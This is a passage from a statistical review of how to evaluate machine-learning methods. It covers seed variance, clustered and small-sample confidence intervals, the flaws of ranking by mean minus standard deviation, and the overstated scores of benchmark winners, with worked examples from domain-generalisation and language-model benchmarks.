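where σ_b² is the variance of pᵢ across problems and μ_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Even unlimited repetition removes only the second term, so it can divide the variance by at most 1 + μ_w/σ_b². Zhou and colleagues call this limit the variance ceiling.

Repetition could reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1.34 for the median model, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71 across models. Because the width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, repetition could narrow it by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. The gain is small because, on about 80% of the problems, the models passed all five runs or failed all five. Doubling the number of problems would narrow every interval by 29%.

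The ceiling does not depend on the number of problems, so repetition helps a small test set no more, in relative terms, than a large one of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues recalculated the median ceiling on random subsets and got 1.31 for 30 problems, 1.33 for 50 and 1.34 for 70. Using fewer problems mainly made the estimate less certain. It fell between 1.20 and 1.45 in 90% of the subsets of 30, and between 1.28 and 1.40 in 90% of the subsets of 70.

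Good new problems can be expensive, however, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Repeated runs don't count as extra problems. Five runs on each of 99 problems give 495 results, but using n = 495 in the binomial formula makes the confidence interval for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should be. With corrected intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent entries on the leaderboard.

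Wang found that repeating each problem helps much more in paired comparisons than for a single score. On MATH-500, the choice of problems typically contributed less than half as much standard error as randomness in the answers. Enough repetition could therefore cut the variance by a factor of 5 or more, which would narrow the interval by at least 55%. The two findings are compatible because differences in difficulty cause most of the error in a single score but largely cancel when two models answer the same problems, so randomness in the answers becomes the larger source of error.

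The models' settings also differed. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which is low and makes answers vary less from run to run. On another coding test, Wang found that the choice of problems contributed more to the uncertainty at a temperature of 0.2, and randomness in the answers contributed more at 0.8. Most image classifiers give the same answer every time, so repeating the experiment means retraining them with a new seed, which takes far more computation than generating another answer from a language model.

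### Items that come in clusters

The formulas so far treat the items as independent, but ten image patches from one patient tell us less than ten patches from different patients. If each cluster has m items, and the results on two items from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

For 200 patches from 20 patients, a within-patient correlation of ρ = 0.3 raises the standard error at 70% accuracy by a factor of 1.9, from 3.2 to 6.2 percentage points. The patches carry about as much information as 54 independent ones.

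*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Each draw contained 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across random draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time. For the estimated ρ of 0.74, the formula predicts that the standard deviation increases by a factor of 2.8. The measured factor was 3.5, because the draws with 100 templates used a large part of a limited pool, so their scores varied less than the formula assumes.

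For clustered items, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. If y is the result on an item and ȳ the overall mean, the calculation has three steps:

1. Within each cluster, add up the differences y − ȳ.
2. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
3. Take the square root and divide by the number of items n.

When a model does well on some clusters and badly on others, the differences within a cluster have the same sign, so they add up to a large total. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only about 10% larger than the ordinary one. For paired comparisons, the same steps apply to the differences between two models' results.

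This correction needs many clusters. When Qiu tried a similar one, resampling whole clusters, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one. How much clusters differ can't be estimated from a single cluster, and the same problem arises with a single target hospital if the claim is about hospitals in general. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and widened the ordinary intervals by the factor above. On the concentrated test sets, coverage rose to between 93% and 98%.

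### Very small test sets

The usual 95% interval is the score ± 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller recommends this interval for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined smaller tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If a model gets all 20 items right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0. Resampling the items does not help, because every resample also contains 20 right answers.

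In their simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often various intervals contained the true value. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy p and z = 1.96 is

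( p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely is almost the same. For 14 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%, and the usual normal-approximation interval runs from 50% to 90%. Both are far too wide to separate methods that differ by a few percentage points.

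The main simulations favour the Bayesian interval because they draw the true accuracies from the same distribution it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian interval's coverage generally stayed at or above that of the usual interval. At 100 items, the usual interval's shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is much smaller than the 44 points Qiu found when intervals ignored clusters. The shortfall matters more when researchers divide a large benchmark into subtasks or judge a method by its worst group, because each score may then depend on only a few dozen items.

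## Ranking methods by mean minus standard deviation

Many results tables give each method a mean m and a standard deviation s across training runs. A ranking can take both into account by giving each method the score

m − k·s

where k sets the penalty for unstable results and is usually 1. The method that got 68, 71 and 77 per cent in the earlier example, with a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 4.6, scores 67.4. It ranks below a method that gets 70 every time, although its average is two points higher. Whether this order makes sense depends on what the ranking is for, because people use this formula, or something very like it, to answer three different questions.

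### Three questions with similar formulas

The standard deviation s is the right measure of spread for estimating how well a single run will do if its seed is unlucky. If scores are normally distributed, about 84% of runs score above m − s and 95% score above m − 1.64·s.

Someone comparing methods in general may want to know instead how low a method's true average could be. That calls for a lower confidence bound, which uses the standard error:

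m − z·s/√n

For a 95% bound from three runs, z has to be 2.92 rather than 1.64, because s is itself an estimate. The plain score m − s is also a lower bound on the average, but its confidence level rises with the number of runs, from 89% for three to more than 99% for ten. As runs accumulate, the penalty therefore becomes far too large for bounding the average.

Readers also use the ± ranges as an informal test of whether two methods differ. They treat method 1 as better if m₁ − s₁ is higher than m₂ + s₂, and treat the methods as tied if the ranges overlap. This check compares two methods, so it doesn't give each one its own score. It also becomes stricter with more runs. If both methods have the same s, the means must differ by 2s, which is 2.4 standard errors of the difference with three runs and 4.5 with ten. A test of the difference in means doesn't become stricter in this way.

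### Where the rule appears

No single paper seems to have introduced m − k·s, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, for comparing generalisation methods. Weighing an average against its spread is familiar from finance. Harry Markowitz popularised it for choosing investments in the 1950s, and Bruno de Finetti had described a similar model in 1940 (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013, *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*).

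A score of exactly this type appeared in a contest run by the lender Home Credit, which wanted predictions of loan defaults that would stay reliable over time. Slides from the Erdős Institute give the formula. It takes the model's Gini score for each week, which measures how well the model orders borrowers by risk, and fits a straight line with slope a to the weekly scores. The final score is

mean Gini + 88·min(0, a) − 0.5·(standard deviation of the weekly scores around the line)

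The middle term penalises a decline, and the last is a k·s penalty with k = 0.5. But s here is the spread between weeks, and a model that is steady from week to week could still vary a lot between training seeds. Subtracting the spread across target domains, which *DGSAM* reports, would instead reward a method for doing equally well on every target.

Research on distribution shift more often uses error bars as thresholds. *OoD-Bench* (2021) gives a method +1 on a dataset if its mean accuracy is above ERM's standard-error bar, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is inside. The method's ranking score is the sum over datasets. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) uses the same score and reports that its method was the only one to consistently outperform ERM on both types of shift it tested.

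A method can easily cross the threshold by chance, because the threshold includes the uncertainty in ERM's mean but not in the other method's. *OoD-Bench* computes each mean from three results. If a method is exactly as good as ERM and varies just as much, and the results are normally distributed, its mean will fall outside ERM's error bar about 55% of the time. Over three datasets, the number *OoD-Bench* uses for one of its two types of shift, such a method would end with a positive total about 35% of the time. *OoD-Bench* cautions that the ranking score does not show whether an algorithm is definitely better or worse than another.

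### A benchmark where k decides the winner

The multimodal benchmark by Dong and colleagues includes nine methods for recognising actions such as eating or running from video and sound. The actors are humans, animals or cartoon characters. Each method trains on two of these groups and is tested on the third. The table shows each method's accuracy averaged over the three test groups, the standard deviation across three seeds, and the method's rank under each seed.

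| Method | Mean ± standard deviation | m − s | Rank under seeds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 70.95 ± 1.26 | 69.69 | 2, 2, 1 |
| SimMMDG | 70.81 ± 1.13 | 69.68 | 1, 1, 2 |
| MBCD | 70.17 ± 0.95 | 69.22 | 3, 4, 3 |
| JAT | 69.75 ± 0.87 | 68.88 | 4, 6, 4 |
| CMRF | 69.35 ± 1.54 | 67.81 | 5, 3, 6 |
| ERM | 68.93 ± 1.59 | 67.34 | 6, 5, 7 |
| RNA-Net | 68.75 ± 1.71 | 67.04 | 7, 8, 8 |
| GMP | 68.72 ± 2.13 | 66.59 | 8, 7, 5 |
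| NEL | 67.94 ± 1.80 | 66.14 | 9, 9, 9 |

With k = 1, all nine methods keep the order of their means, but MOOSA's lead over SimMMDG shrinks from 0.14 points to 0.01. To find the k at which two methods tie, set m₁ − k·s₁ equal to m₂ − k·s₂ and solve for k:

k = (m₁ − m₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

If the score is the mean minus k standard deviations, MOOSA and SimMMDG tie at k = 0.14/0.13, or about 1.08, and SimMMDG leads for any larger k. Two methods' scores cross at a positive k only if the method with the higher mean also has the higher standard deviation. MOOSA has a higher mean and a lower standard deviation than ERM, so it stays ahead for every k above zero.

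Small technical choices can change which method ranks first. Because the table rounds to two decimals, the true crossing point could be anywhere from 0.93 to 1.25, so the printed figures are too coarse to determine which method leads at k = 1. If the software divided by n to compute the standard deviations, switching to n − 1 would move the crossing point to 0.88 and put SimMMDG first. A lower confidence bound ranks MOOSA first with the usual z of 1.64, but SimMMDG first with 2.92, the t value for three runs.

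SimMMDG beat MOOSA under two of the three seeds, but MOOSA has the higher mean because its one win was larger than its two losses combined. Dong and colleagues conclude that the order of the leading methods is not reliable. They also note that the ranking is steadier at its ends, since MOOSA and SimMMDG took the top two places under every seed and NEL always came last.

Checking whether the ± ranges overlap does not reveal that stability. All nine ranges contain 69.7, so a reader who treats overlapping ranges as ties would conclude that the benchmark separated none of the methods, not even MOOSA from NEL. The *OoD-Bench* score would separate several. ERM's standard error is 0.92, so MOOSA, SimMMDG and MBCD would get +1 and NEL would get −1.

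The ± values also do not all seem to measure the same thing. For five methods, including MOOSA, SimMMDG and ERM, the ± on the overall mean matches the average of the method's standard deviations on the three targets to within 0.01. That average equals the standard deviation of the overall score only if the scores on the three targets are perfectly correlated, and is otherwise too large. MBCD's standard deviations on the three targets are 1.03, 0.76 and 2.37, which average 1.39, but its printed ± is 0.95. If the table averaged MBCD's standard deviations as it appears to for MOOSA, MBCD would look less stable than MOOSA instead of more stable, and no positive k would put it ahead.

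### What three runs reveal about the spread

Even a correctly calculated standard deviation is a poor estimate when it comes from three runs. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

s·√( (n − 1)/b )  to  s·√( (n − 1)/a )

where a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs, a is 0.051 and b is 7.38. The table shows the resulting intervals and how often two equally stable methods would have very different values of s by chance.

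| Runs per method | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | One s at least twice the other | One s at least three times the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | 21% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | 5% | 0.3% |

MOOSA's standard deviation of 1.26 is therefore compatible with true values from about 0.7 to 7.9. If MOOSA and SimMMDG were equally stable, the ratio between their measured standard deviations would be at least as large as the one observed about 89% of the time. So the difference of 0.13 that decides their order when k is above 1.08 is no evidence that SimMMDG is more stable.

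Subtracting such a rough estimate makes the ranking noisier. With three runs, m − s varies 28% more from one set of seeds to another than the mean alone. On average, only 76% of new runs beat m − s, rather than the 84% that would if m and s were exact instead of estimates. Reaching 84% would require subtracting about 1.5s.

Papers nevertheless present a small ± as an advantage. *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (Rai and Kurmi, 2026) adds a penalty to existing training methods that makes a network's features depend less on which parts of an image it attends to. One test used VLCS, a dataset of photographs from four collections, and held out each collection in turn as the target. Adding the penalty to Group DRO with a small network raised average accuracy from 57.06 ± 1.79 to 58.86 ± 0.15 over three seeds. The paper lists Group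 DRO among the methods whose seed variance the penalty reduced. The improvement is 1.8 points in mean accuracy and 3.4 points in m − s.

If the penalty had no effect on stability, two standard deviations this far apart would occur about 1.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison, because Rai and Kurmi report 20 such pairs, from five training methods on each of two datasets with two networks. Among 20 independent pairs, at least one ratio this large would turn up about one time in four. With the penalty, the standard deviation fell in ten pairs and rose in ten, including a rise from 0.11 to 0.68 for CORAL with the larger network on VLCS. Mean accuracy rose in 19 of the 20 pairs, so the evidence that the penalty improves accuracy is much better than the evidence that it improves stability.

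The spreads on the separate targets also suggest that the 0.15 was luck. With the penalty, Group DRO's standard deviations on the four collections were 2.90, 2.46, 4.15 and 0.65. If these scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of 1.42. The same calculation without the penalty gives 1.44. The three overall averages were apparently so close because high scores on some collections happened to offset low ones on others. Someone who deployed one of these models on images like those in the third collection would still face a spread of about four points.

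Ten runs give a much better basis for claiming that one method is more stable than another. *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a smaller standard deviation over ten runs as a benefit of its method in digit recognition. On one target, digits on coloured backgrounds, ERM scored 63.00 with a standard deviation of 3.20, and one version of the new method scored 69.44 with a standard deviation of 0.57. If the two were equally stable, a difference in standard deviation this large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 comparisons. However, another version had a larger standard deviation than ERM on the same target, 4.32, and almost the same mean.

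### When a better run lowers the score

The penalty also applies to unusually high results, and more runs would not fix this. Suppose one method scores 60, 60 and 60 and another scores 60, 60 and 90. The second method is never worse than the first. Its mean is 70, its deviations are −10, −10 and +20, and its standard deviation is √(600/2) = 17.3. With k = 1, its score is therefore 52.7, which ranks it below the first method's 60.

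Results like these are plausible under distribution shift. In the experiments of Tartaglini and colleagues, models learned a general rule with some seeds but not with others. If only one of a method's several runs learns the rule, m − s can rank that method below one that never learns it.

How large k has to be for this to happen depends on the number of runs. Suppose n runs all have the same score, and one of them then improves by d points. The mean rises by d/n and the standard deviation rises from zero to d/√n, so the score changes by

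d/n − k·d/√n = (d/n)·(1 − k·√n)

Improving a run can lower the score, the mean minus k standard deviations, if k is larger than 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. This threshold is 0.58 for three runs and 0.32 for ten. If k is at or below the threshold, improving a run never lowers the score, whatever the other runs are. For a lower confidence bound, k equals z/√n, so improving a run can lower the bound if z is greater than 1, as it is for the usual 95% bound.

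Any fixed k above zero therefore fails once there are enough runs. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) states the general result for financial risk. Adding any positive multiple of the standard deviation to an expected loss gives a measure that is not monotonic, so it can rate one position as riskier than another even though its losses are never larger.

Ranking options by their mean minus k standard deviations can place a clearly worse option level with a better one, or above it. The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch used this objection against Markowitz's approach in 1969, and economists have argued about it since. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal probability. Ticket B is clearly better, but A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, while B has a mean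 of 20 and a standard deviation of 25. With k = 1 both score −5, and with any larger k ticket A scores higher. Borch concluded that no rational person could ever be indifferent between two different combinations of mean and standard deviation. Johnstone and Lindley consider that too strong. They think the example shows only that a rational person cannot be indifferent between every pair of options that have those two combinations.

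If the scores of all methods are normally distributed and their true means and standard deviations are known, m − k·s never ranks a method below one that it equals or beats at every percentile. This is because one normal distribution can be at least as good as another at every percentile only if both have the same standard deviation and the first has an equal or higher mean. But researchers have samples of three or five runs, and even a method with normally distributed scores will sometimes have one unusually good run that increases s enough to lower m − k·s.

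### Scores that count only the bad runs

Spread still matters because people who deploy a model usually deploy one run, and the harm from a bad run may outweigh the benefit of a good one. Without distribution shift, they could test several runs on held-out data and discard the weak ones. Shift makes this harder. In Jordan's ImageNet experiment, source accuracy barely indicated which runs would do well on the target.

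In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about language models, where the spread comes from changes in the instructions that tell a model how to behave. They tested 13 models on three multiple-choice tests, using several sets of instructions that differed in style but asked for the same thing, and graded each model from AAA to BBB by how much its average score varied. They point out that software built on language models often calls the model many times in a row, so one wrongly formatted answer can spoil the whole task. For such uses, they advise selecting the models with a low spread first, then comparing averages among only those models.

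That advice gives much more weight to stability than m − s does. Qwen3-32B received an AAA with an average of 59.1 and a standard deviation of 1.30, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite received a BBB with an average of 67.3 and a standard deviation of 2.63. Under m − k·s, Qwen ranks higher only if k is above 6. A result two standard deviations below Gemini's average, 62.0, is still better than one two standard deviations above Qwen's, 61.7. A buyer who followed the grades would get a steadier model that almost always does worse on this measure.

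Gemini's results also carry a risk that the overall average doesn't show. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, its standard deviation was 11.07, compared with 2.90 for Qwen, and Qwen would rank ahead there on m − s, by 59.3 to 57.5. Gemini's variations on the three tests partly cancelled out in the average, much as Group DRO's did across the four photo collections. Someone worried about bad outcomes should therefore measure the spread on the task or target where they will use the model.

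Several scores address that worry directly, without penalising good runs:

- The worst run is the lowest score among the n runs.
- A low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, is the score that a chosen share of runs fall below.
- The average of the worst runs, for example the worst fifth, also takes into account how bad the bad runs are.

None of these scores can fall when a run improves. The following example compares two of them with m − s.

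| Scores of three runs | Mean | m − s | Worst run | Average of the two worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60, 60, 90 | 70 | 52.7 | 60 | 60 |
| 50, 80, 80 | 70 | 52.7 | 50 | 65 |

The last two methods have the same mean and standard deviation, so they have the same m − s, although one has an unusually good run and the other an unusually bad one. Ranking by the worst run separates them. Ranking by the average of the two worst runs puts the last method first, because its second-worst run is much better than the others'. The right order depends on how much harm a score of 50 would do compared with one of 60.

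The worst run also has a simple interpretation that does not need a normal distribution. If all runs come from the same procedure and ties are rare, a new run is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 scores, so it falls below the worst of the n earlier runs with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability is 25% for three runs, 17% for five and 5% for 19. A new run therefore beats the worst of five about 83% of the time, which is close to how often it should beat m − s if scores are normally distributed. Because the minimum tends to fall as runs are added, a fair comparison needs the same number of runs for each method. With only three runs, a 10th percentile adds little to the minimum.

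*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) ranks models by the averages of their worst outputs. One model dominates another if the average of its worst p% of outputs is at least as high for every p up to 100. Anyone who likes higher scores and dislikes risk would choose the dominant model. The paper lists the mean combined with the standard deviation as "not consistent" with this order, since a dominant model can have the lower m − s. Subtracting the average shortfall below the mean is consistent with it. Runs of 60, 60 and 90 have shortfalls of 10, 10 and 0, so they score 70 − 6.7 = 63.3, more than a method that always scores 60. However, the average shortfall below the mean equals the average excess above it, so runs of 50, 80 and 80 also score 63.3.

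The choice of score changed the ranking in their tests. Flan-T5, an older language model, ranked sixth by the share of metrics on which it beat other models, but close to last when the ranking took its worst outputs into account. That study measured the spread across a model's outputs rather than across training seeds, but the same calculation works for either.

Someone choosing between two methods for a single training run can also estimate how often a run of one would beat a run of the other. If scores are normally distributed, a MOOSA run would beat a SimMMDG run about 53% of the time and an ERM run about 84% of the time, based on Dong and colleagues' figures. These estimates are rough because they use standard deviations from three runs. Readers can't make better estimates from a table with only m and s, nor can they recover the worst run or the average of the worst two. Publishing the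 score of every run would let them apply whichever rule suits their purpose.

### A test on held-out seeds

If penalising spread is useful, methods chosen with the penalty should do better on seeds not used to choose them. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for prompts, the instructions that accompany each question to a language model. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and tried them on three small open-weight models.

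All 20 prompts were compared on random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions, with each of five seeds selecting a different subset. The order of the prompts was often fairly stable across seeds, but the top prompt varied. For the model Phi-3-mini on 200 mathematics problems, the rank correlation between seeds averaged 0.91, yet three different prompts came first across the five seeds. On 50 MMLU questions, a different prompt came first for each seed.

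Du and colleagues then held out each of the five seeds in turn, chose a prompt using the other four, and measured its accuracy on the held-out seed. They chose either the prompt with the highest mean or the one with the highest lower bound, m − s/√4, which is m − k·s with k = 0.5.

Ranking by the lower bound led to higher average accuracy than ranking by the mean in six of the 18 combinations of model, test and subset size, lower accuracy in four, and the same accuracy in eight. Averaged over all 18, the lower bound was ahead by 0.4 percentage points, but the mean was very slightly ahead when Qwen2.5-7B on 50 mathematics problems was excluded. In that case, accuracy was 31.2% with the lower bound and 22.8% with the mean.

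Du and colleagues describe the lower bound as consistently matching or improving on the mean for mathematics problems, but in their results the mean did better in two of those nine cases. They also suggest that the bound helps most when results are noisy. The large gain with 50 problems fits that idea, but for the same model the mean did better with 100 problems and the bound did better again with 200. Accuracy was no steadier with the bound. Its standard deviation across held-out seeds was lower than with the mean in five cases and higher in six.

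The study's design may explain why the penalty made so little difference. The models always picked the most likely word, so the seeds changed only which questions the prompts were tested on. With random subsets of 50 questions, any prompt with 30% accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, however reliable it is. When every candidate has nearly the same true spread, the penalty lowers all their scores by about the same amount, and the remaining differences in the penalty come mostly from the error in estimating s from four results. The penalty could be more useful for training methods, whose true spreads can differ more, but the study did not test this and involved no distribution shift.

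## How often another set of seeds would change the ranking

New seeds can change the order of a ranking, whether or not it penalises spread. When the ranking uses mean accuracy, the chance of a change depends on the true gap between the methods, the spread between their runs and the number of runs.

### The chance that the worse method comes out ahead

Suppose one method's true average on the target is Δ points higher than another's. Single runs vary around these averages with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and each method gets n independent seeds. The measured difference then varies around Δ with a standard error of √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n). If it is normally distributed, the worse method comes out ahead with probability

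Φ( −Δ / √( (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n ) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If the true gap between two methods is 1 point and each has a seed standard deviation of 2 points, then with three seeds per method the standard error of the difference is √(8/3) = 1.63, and the worse method wins with probability Φ(−0.61), or 27%. The last column gives the probability that two independent comparisons disagree, which is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the worse method wins.

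| Seeds per method | Worse method comes out ahead | A repetition with new seeds reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 39% |
| 5 | 21% | 34% |
| 10 | 13% | 23% |
| 63 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Putting the better method first takes far fewer seeds than showing that it is better. By the same reasoning as for test items, an 80% chance of a significant difference at the 5% level requires about

n = 7.85 · (σ₁² + σ₂²)/Δ²

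seeds per method, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². In the example this comes to 63, or 64 if the calculation allows for estimating σ from the data. With ten seeds, the order is right 87% of the time, but a t-test would find a significant difference only about 18% of the time. Halving the gap to half a point raises the requirement to about 250 seeds. The spread matters as much as the gap. With the standard deviation of 0.257 points that Jordan found on ImageNet-Sketch, 26 seeds would be enough to detect a gap of 0.2 points.

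The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs that share one hyperparameter search also share its luck. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean of n such runs as

σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) · ρσ²

where ρ is the average correlation between runs. The second term does not shrink as n grows. With ρ = 0.2, even unlimited seeds give no more precision than five complete repetitions, each with its own search.

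On the five tasks studied, up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights were at best about as precise as two complete repetitions. Runs that varied everything except the hyperparameters, including the data split, were as precise as between two and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 complete repetitions. An experimenter with time for only one hyperparameter search therefore gains more by varying the data split along with the seed than by running more seeds on the same split.

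### The winner's overstated score

With more than two methods, the one at the top is likely to have had good luck as well as a good method. If K methods are equally good and their measured means have independent normal errors, the highest mean exceeds the true average by

c(K) · σ/√n

on average, where c(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two methods, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. The table applies this to a seed standard deviation of 2 points. The last two columns are for a different case, in which one method really is 1 point better than all the others.

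| Methods compared | Winner overstated by, 3 seeds | Winner overstated by, 10 seeds | Better method comes first, 3 seeds | Better method comes first, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points | 73% | 87% |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 0.7 points | 45% | 68% |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 1.0 points | 30% | 54% |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 1.2 points | 19% | 41% |

Someone who tries ten equally good variants of a method with three seeds each, and publishes the best, will therefore overstate its accuracy by 1.8 points on average. The same effect could explain CORAL's 0.2-point lead over ERM at the top of DomainBed's first table. Given the errors printed there, the best scorer among nine equally good methods would be expected to land about 0.2 points above their true average.

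The choice of test items causes the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the overstatement on 14 language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they repeatedly ranked the models on a random sample of the tasks, somewhat smaller than the full set, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled the average excess to the size of the full benchmark. The estimates for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest came from a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models.

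A February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries. Two models shared first place with 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. In the resampled rankings, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed model came first 26.4% of the time.

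To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark and scored the winner on the other half. The winner's score was 2.38 points too high on average without the correction and off by 0.73 points with it. The correction needs many tasks to resample, so it would not work on three seeds. A simpler remedy for seeds is to choose the winner with one set and report its accuracy on another.

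### The hospital comparison in WILDS

The Camelyon17 results of Koh and colleagues are the best-known case of variation between seeds hiding the differences between methods. Their ten-seed comparison included ERM, CORAL, Group DRO and IRM (invariant risk minimisation), which penalises features for which the best classifier differs from hospital to hospital. The last two columns use the formula for a reversal and assume that the measured gaps and spreads are the true ones.

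| Method | Accuracy at the unseen hospital (standard deviation) | ERM's lead | Chance of trailing reversed, 10 new seeds | Chance of trailing reversed, 3 new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 (6.4) | – | – | – |
| Group DRO | 68.4 (7.3) | 1.9 | 27% | 37% |
| IRM | 64.2 (8.1) | 6.1 | 3% | 15% |
| CORAL | 59.5 (7.7) | 10.8 | under 0.1% | 3% |

ERM's standard deviation is 6.4 points, so two ERM runs differ by about 7 points on average, nearly four times its 1.9-point lead over Group DRO. Detecting a true lead of that size with 80% power would take about 205 seeds per method. ERM's lead over IRM is 1.9 times its standard error, just short of significance, so only the lead over CORAL is clearly significant. At another hospital, which Koh and colleagues used to tune the methods, the order was roughly reversed, with CORAL and IRM tied for first and ERM last, but all four methods were within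 1.3 points of one another.

Koh and colleagues responded by asking for ten seeds instead of the usual three in leaderboard entries for this dataset. Ten seeds are enough to distinguish methods that differ by ten points, but they help little in distinguishing methods separated by the small gaps that usually determine a ranking.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added random changes to the training images, including colour changes that imitate different stains. This raised ERM from 70.8% to 82.0%, but its standard deviation stayed at about 7 points. Two methods that also used unlabelled images from the target hospital were more accurate and varied much less between seeds. Noisy Student, which trains new models on an earlier model's predictions, reached 86.7% with a standard deviation of 1.7, and SwAV, which learns from unlabelled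 images before the main training, reached 91.4% with 2.0. With those standard deviations and a true gap of 4.7 points, comparisons using three seeds per method would put the two in the wrong order only about once in a thousand times. Seeing target data gives both methods an advantage, so they do not belong in the same ranking as methods that see none.

Seeds are not the only reason results on this dataset vary. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested many kinds of network and found that those with 95% accuracy on the source ranged from about 50% to 95% at the unseen hospital. The variation remained large after averaging ten runs of each network, which reduces a seed standard deviation of 7 points to 2.2. Much of the remaining variation therefore probably reflects real differences between networks, which their source accuracy did not reveal.

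*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes the spread to underspecification. Its own version of ERM matched the original accuracy with almost no variation between seeds, so the spread depends on the training procedure as well as on the data. The paper also reports that accuracy on fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the target hospital correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. A small labelled sample would be enough to find the good runs, but the methods in such a comparison are not allowed to use one.

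### What happens when researchers redraw the seeds

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured directly how often a ranking changes. They studied detectors, which flag images that belong to none of the training classes, rather than generalisation methods, which aim to classify shifted images correctly. But researchers rank detectors in much the same way, from a few random trials, and face the same problem.

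Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each of five methods. In each trial, they randomly divided the classes of an image dataset into known and unknown ones, trained a network on the known classes and tested how well the method recognised images of the unknown ones. Papers in this field usually average up to five trials, so the researchers drew five from each method's 1,000 and recorded which method had the best average. They repeated this 10,000 times.

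With five trials, ODIN, OpenMax and temperature scaling each had a substantial chance of winning. If five trials were enough to rank the methods reliably, the same one would nearly always win. ODIN, the newest, usually won most often. On one dataset and measure, all five methods, including the simple baseline, won more than 15% of the time. Five equally good methods would each win 20% of the time.

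Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many trials a significance test needed to separate each pair of methods. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairs, and for several pairs even 1,000 were not enough. The small counts may be too low, because testing again after every new trial and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely than a single test would.

More recent studies outside research on distribution shift have found similar instability:

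- *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compared two ways of estimating the error of combined models. Results from three seeds often disagreed about which was better, and even when they agreed, the average over 100 seeds sometimes pointed the other way.
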